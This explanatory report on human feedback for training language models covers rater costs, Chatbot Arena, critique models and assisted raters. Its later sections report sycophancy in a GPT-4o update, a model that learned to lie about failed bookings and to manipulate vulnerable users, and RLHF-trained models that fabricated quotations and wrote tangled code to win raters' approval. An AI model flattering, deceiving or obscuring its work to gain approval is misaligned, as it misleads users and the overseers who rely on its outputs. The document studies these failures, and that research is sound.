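A vendor contract like the one Lambert describes, for about $500,000 over six weeks, presents problems besides the price. Vendors have a limited supply of good raters and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

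After the first weeks of calibration, the developer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. For that, the developer needs its training and testing systems ready before the first delivery. Otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change, and the data becomes outdated while engineers finish the systems.

A developer who falls behind can't easily pause, because vendors schedule their workforce weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract and have to keep buying comparisons of outputs from a model they no longer trust.

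### What Llama 2's data may have cost

Touvron and colleagues don't report what the comparisons cost. In a blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimates that a million comparisons would cost $300,000 to $670,000, or $0.30 to $0.67 each. At those prices, the full 1,418,091 would cost about $430,000 to $950,000. Sarr leaves out management and quality control, and thinks such hidden costs can double or triple the total.

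All the totals below are estimates. The time and pay in the last row are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Price per comparison | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Sarr's lower price | $0.30 | $0.43 million |
| Sarr's higher price | $0.67 | $0.95 million |
| Sarr's higher price, tripled for hidden costs | $2.01 | $2.9 million |
| Five minutes at $30 an hour | $2.50 | $3.5 million |

The highest total is about eight times the lowest, mainly because Meta hasn't said how long a comparison took or what raters earned. Sarr's lower price looks too low. The two answers together averaged about 470 tokens, or roughly 350 words, and the rater also had to write a request and follow the conversation. If that took three minutes, $0.30 per comparison would come to $6 an hour before the vendor took its share. Lambert's example also suggests the price is too low. At $500,000 for six weeks, 14 weeks would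 cost about $1.2 million, and that is the rate for a smaller contract. A total in the low millions seems most likely.

Computing probably cost more than the raters did. Meta used 3.3 million hours of processor time for pretraining, the stage before any human feedback. At the $2.50 an hour that Sarr assumes for renting a processor, that would be about $8.3 million. For the Atari games in 2017, the raters had cost more than the computing.

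### What developers have published since

Few developers have described their human comparisons in as much detail as Meta did in 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta used Llama 2's comparisons and reports finding no related information in the follow-up work. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and collection methods. Part of the reason is that vendors' default terms often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data.

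The largest recent public datasets come from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs of answers, about 3% of Llama 2's total, up from 9,125 in the previous version, HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA bought three to five judgements per pair, where OpenAI had usually bought one. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, so most can have judged only a few dozen pairs each. Raters for science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters for code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

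NVIDIA reports very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 and 0.878 for HelpSteer2, but it calculated these figures after removing many of the disagreements. For each pair, it kept only the three judgements closest to each other, and it dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

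Suppose five raters score a pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and their scores are −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. NVIDIA's method would keep the first three scores and record a clear preference for the first answer, although two of the five raters preferred the second. This may well produce cleaner training data, but it also means that the 0.890 doesn't measure how often two people judging the same pair would agree, and it isn't comparable with Meta's much lower figures for helpfulness.

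The choice of vendor may also have affected the judgements. Scale AI's raters, who handled general questions, science and code, mostly called one answer "better". Raters from the translation company Translated, who handled other languages, mostly judged the two answers to be nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual requests were easier and the answers more alike.

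Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to judge outputs in 2025, even though they had the strongest models and could have used those instead. The companies have not disclosed how much of the preference data behind their latest models comes from people rather than AI feedback.

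## Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o: free judgements from users

Meta's raters had to write requests before they could judge the answers. Chatbot users already write requests, and they can click to show which answers they like. If those clicks were as good as paid comparisons, developers could save most of what they spend on raters.

The largest public collection of such clicks comes from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a student project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Nobody pays the voters, but they can use the models for free.

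In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 82 million votes. That is nearly 60 times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. At the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier for a five-minute task, 82 million judgements would cost $205 million. The site had also hosted more than 700 million conversations, so it collected roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

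### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that reward models use, on a scale borrowed from chess. If model A has score A and model B has score B, then, leaving ties aside,

P(a voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means that A should win ten times out of eleven. The leading models are much closer together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the late November ranking, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The formula gives Carbon a 51% chance of winning a vote against Argon, and only a 55% chance against Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which tied for 18th place with 1,490 points.

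Separating models this similar takes many votes. In September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, after 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a margin of error of 4 points after 72,099 votes. At $2.50 each, 27,189 comparisons would cost about $68,000 for a single model, and they still wouldn't be enough to tell which of these two was better.

### Length, formatting and tone

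In 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did surprisingly well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience of them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran the site, tested whether the way answers looked could explain this. The researchers added style to the formula. In the simpler notation used for reward models, it becomes

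P(a voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cs))

Here s measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and c is how strongly length sways voters. An algorithm estimates c and the models' scores together from the votes. If two models are equally good, s is 1 and c is 0.25, the model with the longer answer wins 56% of the time. Ranking the models by a and b alone estimates how they would do if their answers were equally long.

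The researchers added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Arena reports that length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude rose. Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

The adjustment can remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good ones. The votes alone can't fully separate the effect of length or tone from that of quality. A cleaner test would be to change an answer's length or tone without changing its content, as OpenAI's researchers did when they shortened summaries.

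A correction for style also can't do much about false statements, which may be just as long and well formatted as true ones. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy clearly improved the judgements of AI judges, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. This makes sense if the crowdworkers hadn't noticed the errors, because being asked to rate accuracy wouldn't show them which claims were false.

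Still, votes reflect a model's intelligence as well as its style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena votes to estimate what users gain from newer models. Improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% of the gain in coding, where users can often run the program and see whether it works.

### Choosing a model to win votes

A high place on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to build models that win votes. In April 2025 Meta did well on Arena with a version of Llama 4 that wasn't the one people could download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog).

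Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants can publish the best result and keep the others private, so some of the published score may be luck.

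Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. The estimate is plausible, because with 3,000 votes chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score roughly 14 points too high. An 11-point gain is small, but it would have lifted the seventh-placed model to third in the November 2026 ranking.

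New votes remove only the effect of luck, though. A variant that voters really do prefer keeps its lead. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues worry that developers are finding the model best suited to Arena. Both can be true, and more votes can't distinguish between them, because a chattier variant that voters consistently prefer will keep winning whether or not it is more useful.

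The large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data on Arena. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but training on Arena's requests very likely helps at least a little.

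Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly, but not to publish the private scores. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

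Arena's votes are mainly used to rank models, but OpenAI used clicks from its own users to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

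OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a much fuller account published on 2 May, explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

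OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 3. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the honest answer wins by 3.4 to 3.2. At a weight of 0.6, it loses by 3.6 to 3.8, and training starts to favour flattery even if nobody intended it.

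OpenAI's checks before release mostly gave good results. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked fine, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery in the feedback that trains a model, they will probably do the same when testing it.

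OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them reported that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

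OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to staff's hands-on impressions, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Data on long-term satisfaction is much harder to collect than a thumbs-up, and the second account doesn't explain how OpenAI would measure it.

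### Why agreeable answers win

Paid raters reward flattery too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. A language model described how the two answers in each pair differed, and the researchers then checked which differences predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers.

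The researchers then tested this directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared three kinds of answer: a sycophantic one that agreed with the user and argued the point convincingly, a bare correction that only told the user they were wrong, and a fuller correction that also explained why. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, perhaps partly because the bare correction had so little detail. The sycophantic answer usually scored below the fuller correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

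People also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. Combining several people's judgements helped but didn't solve the problem, which suggests that people made some of the same errors.

ChatGPT's users are probably worse placed to judge answers than these raters. A rater reads about somebody else's false belief and has no stake in it, while a user asking about their own theory or quarrel with a friend already has a side. Paid raters can also spend time checking, although those under time pressure can be misled too.

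### Training on what users reward

Flattery affects most users a little, but a model could also learn to treat a few users very badly, because it can adapt to whoever it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with users simulated by another language model. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on these users' ratings in settings such as therapy conversations and help with bookings. For example, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through even when the booking system had failed.

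In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. An average satisfaction score would barely reveal this. If approval among these users rose from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by just one percentage point, which a developer would take as a small improvement.

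Having another AI model screen the training conversations helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed it. The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on sensible feedback from most users to offset the feedback from such users. It doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

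Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to an answer with a heart. Meta combined this score with others for helpfulness and safety, and in a live test the number of hearts rose by 28%. The researchers found that the model could exploit the heart score, so they had to balance it carefully against the others. This fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which user feedback did harm after weakening the signal that had limited its influence.

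### What free judgements cost

Somebody still has to pay for the answers that users judge. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, Arena planned to spend most of a $100 million funding round on running models for its visitors. It earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor report, says that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Yupp, a competitor with a similar plan, attracted more than 1.3 million users. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp still closed in March 2026 because it couldn't find enough demand.

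A thumbs-up from a user costs a company with its own chatbot almost nothing, because the company has already paid to answer the request. The judgement is also on-policy by default, because it concerns the model people are using that day. The requests are real, and they come from far more kinds of people than any vendor could recruit. Users also know what they wanted. Meta screened its raters for agreement with its staff, but users can tell a company that its staff have misjudged what people need. On questions of taste, such as how formal or brief an answer should be, users are arguably the best judges available.

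Users' clicks are free, but they can favour wrong answers. Users decide when to give feedback, and they rarely check facts first. Suppose 100 people receive an answer with a serious mistake. Ten notice, and two of those click thumbs-down. Of the 90 who don't notice, nine click thumbs-up. Nine of the 11 clicks are then positive, so the wrong answer has an approval rate of 82%. The rate would be the same with a million readers who behaved this way.

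Developers could get more representative judgements by changing how they ask for them. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking for which Scale AI periodically interrupts ordinary chats and asks users to compare their model's answer with a rival's, so users don't choose when to make a comparison. The ranking also adjusts for each answer's loading time, length and formatting.

Asking users for their judgement later could help with errors they can't see at first. Someone who asks for a recipe can judge it better after cooking it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheap version of this idea, in which a language model simulated the result of following a chatbot's advice, such as buying a product it recommended. Raters saw the simulated outcome before they judged the advice. Models trained on these judgements served people's goals better than models trained on immediate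 reactions. Shopping outcomes are fairly easy to simulate, and a real customer finds out within days whether the product has the promised feature. Someone who takes advice to leave a job or end a friendship may wait years to learn whether it was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

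## Whole books and program code: helping people judge long work

Some work takes much longer to check than a chatbot's answer. To judge a summary of a novel, a rater has to read the novel, which takes more than 12 hours. Reviewing a short computer program can take most of an hour, and even experienced programmers miss serious mistakes. OpenAI's researchers divided the book task into pieces that a rater could judge in minutes, and they trained a model to point out possible faults in code.

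### Summarising a book in steps

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. Raters didn't have time to read a whole book.

A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries per book. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the whole book. To help the model follow the plot, the program also showed it summaries of what had come before.

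Raters could judge any step in this process. For a passage, they read the 600 tokens and chose the better of two summaries. For a later step, they read the dozen or so summaries the model had been given and compared two attempts to condense them. OpenAI told raters to judge each attempt only against the model's input for that step, even when that input was itself a summary, so they could judge the last step without reading the book.

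Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage, so the average time per comparison, including reading, fell to 1.8 minutes. At $30 an hour, that is $0.90 per comparison. Just reading a whole book would cost $360. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on about 100,000 small tasks would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. A rater who has finished a book can judge many summaries of it, which would narrow the gap, but the model would still learn from far fewer books.

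### What the steps lose

To test the finished summaries, OpenAI still had to pay people to read whole books. Two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's from 1 to 7, which took more than 1,000 hours in total. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

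The final summaries also scored well below the individual steps, because mistakes build up over about four rounds of summarising. If each round keeps 90% of the important facts, only 66% reach the final summary (0.9⁴).

Raters can't correct an early mistake either, because the later steps treat the summaries as true. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater at the next step would have had good reason to mark down a summary that left out the proposal.

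Dividing a task assumes that people can judge the parts separately without losing anything that matters to the whole. This is often untrue of novels. A detail in the second chapter of a mystery may matter only because of the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary could miss the theme even if raters judged every step perfectly. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

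Training on the later steps was surprisingly difficult. A model trained on steps from the whole process did no better than one trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that joined them. The researchers couldn't fully explain this, but they found that raters, who relied on the model's summaries from the previous step, agreed less when those summaries were incoherent.

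Wu and colleagues thought it might help to let raters consult the book when a summary looked confusing. This is fairly easy because the summary is built in steps, so a rater can trace a doubtful statement back to the passage it came from. The researchers decided against it partly because GPT-3 could process so little text at once. Today's models can process a whole novel, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

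### Models that point out flaws

OpenAI's other remedy is to give the rater the whole work along with a list of possible problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) reasoned that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, so they trained models to write critiques of summaries that answered a question about a text. In one example, the summary said that a story about a king took place in a medieval kingdom. Only the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve," reveal that the setting is a video game, and the critique pointed this out.

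Raters who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than raters who saw none, in about the same time. With critiques, the share of model-written summaries in which raters found at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%.

Those raters might have been accepting bad critiques. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw, and describe the flaws to provide an answer key. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted raters' critiques to be valid and 71% of the assisted raters', so the extra critiques weren't just bad ones.

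The models also seemed to detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention, so raters couldn't act on them. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used a model's estimates of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the critiques the model wrote, with a person judging how serious each one was. The estimates led to better choices, and larger models didn't close the gap.

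### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to program code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, on raters' comparisons of critiques. In one example, a user wanted a function that could open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get past this check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2".

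The researchers compared CriticGPT with programmers from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. These programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. At $100 an hour, each critique would cost $83, even though most of the programs were only a few hundred tokens long.

For one test, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, described it, and checked that the current critic sometimes missed it. The other test used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had already caught. Neither set is quite like the mistakes that raters need help with. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder to find than natural ones, but models don't usually make mistakes of that sort. The natural bugs were easier to find, since a rater had already found them without help from the critic.

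Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time. When a person worked with CriticGPT, contractors preferred the joint critique to an unassisted person's 60.4% of the time, so adding a person didn't make CriticGPT's critiques more popular.

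Human editing did make CriticGPT's critiques more reliable. On its own, CriticGPT made far more trivial complaints and reported far more invented bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its comments often deleted some but seldom added their own. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's and covered serious problems more fully than critiques people wrote alone. CriticGPT could catch more bugs by making more comments, but it then also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

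CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters scored answers marked "flawless" that low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some of those raters may have believed a false complaint.

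### From finding flaws to choosing the better answer

A longer list of flaws improves preference data only if it helps raters choose the better output. Both OpenAI teams tested this and found little benefit. Saunders and colleagues gave raters critiques while they compared two answers, and used the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as the correct choice. Critiques written by people helped, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance, so the team moved on to counting flaws, where the effect was easier to measure.

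McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two programs for a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of their AI critic made no significant difference. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them, and the critic usually couldn't spot the bug either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a more realistic study with a similar outcome. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

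Critiques help only if raters can tell a good one from a bad one. Contractors agreed fairly well about critiques of code with an inserted bug, because they had a description of the bug to check against. Without such a description, as in real work, they often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having people judge a critique of the critique, because each further step moves from details towards general principles. This could help with a weak argument, but someone deciding whether a bug in encryption code is real still needs to know how the encryption works.

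### When the assistant is wrong

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used questions with an answer key, so the researchers could measure how assistance changed people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and lies. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. Where Sonnet's own answer was right, the raters' majority verdict was correct 7.3 percentage points more often than without help. Where Sonnet was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out:

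0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

With the help, raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, but overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the change. The researchers caution that they did not isolate the effect of the assistance, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

In an earlier experiment, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) chose questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly.

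Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into smaller ones, much as Wu and colleagues had divided books. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It made no difference on tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. The model had split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and left out the one the raters were supposed to answer, which was whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

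Help seems to work better when it gives raters something to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had raters fact-check sentences written by Gemini. They tested nine kinds of assistance on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident. The best kind showed search results and quotations from websites, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. It made raters more accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

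| Assistance | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| Up to three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks, mostly with answers filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

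The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed and the first two rows cover only questions on which the AI was unsure. A rater may be more willing to overrule an AI that gives weak reasons than one that is confidently wrong.

Showing raters both sides of an argument has produced mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after two AIs debated the claim, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Jain and colleagues found that a one-round debate didn't help with fact-checking. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found that arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

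When Recchia and colleagues also had people research a model's answers online, the participants became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues then looked again at the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly by simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which the person knows better.

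Reviewers can still benefit from relying on an assistant that is usually right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers checked whether each case met a list of legal requirements. The AI alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and assisted reviewers generally did better than both. They accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones.

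The benefit can also disappear as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of fact-checkers, now more practised, unassisted accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was least sure, search results and quotations no longer helped, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than raters working alone. A developer who tested an assistant once and then kept using it could be paying for worse judgements, and would find out only by retesting the raters against an answer key.

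## A test of whether training teaches models to fool human judges

When a rater approves a wrong answer, the harm goes beyond one bad comparison in the dataset, because training makes approved outputs more common. A model could therefore learn to make the mistakes that raters tend to miss. Approval would then rise while the quality of the answers stayed the same, and a developer who relied on raters would think the model had improved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect on two tasks with an answer key, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. Their results were striking, but a later review of their code cast doubt on a large part of them.

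### Two tasks with answer keys

One task used QuALITY, a public collection of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit.

Raters saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters therefore had to skim or search for the relevant part.

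The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers to judge the passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Ten other candidates were dropped from each group during training, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Judges earned $3 for a correct judgement of a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, or about $30 to $60 an hour. They earned $9 for a confident, correct judgement of a program.

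The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, using three different rewards:

- For the passages, a "task-specific" reward model learned from people's earlier judgements of answers and arguments about the same kind of question.
- In a separate run on the passages, a "general" reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For the programs, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward matched raters' verdicts almost as closely as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

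### What changed after training

Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They approved the trained models' outputs more often in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
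|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The third row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were.

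With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A majority vote of three independent raters would be right 37% of the time, compared with 41.5% for a single rater.

Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on passages from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

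As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' approval of wrong outputs increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Convincing mistakes

Before training, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers. Sometimes its argument for one answer ended up supporting the other, which raters noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked better. For a question about open-access journals, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and precise sums of money. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. One rater agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

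After training, the model's programs became harder to read. They had fewer separate, labelled parts and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for raters to see that it had left out a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but raters couldn't follow it and approved it after it passed the three tests they wrote.

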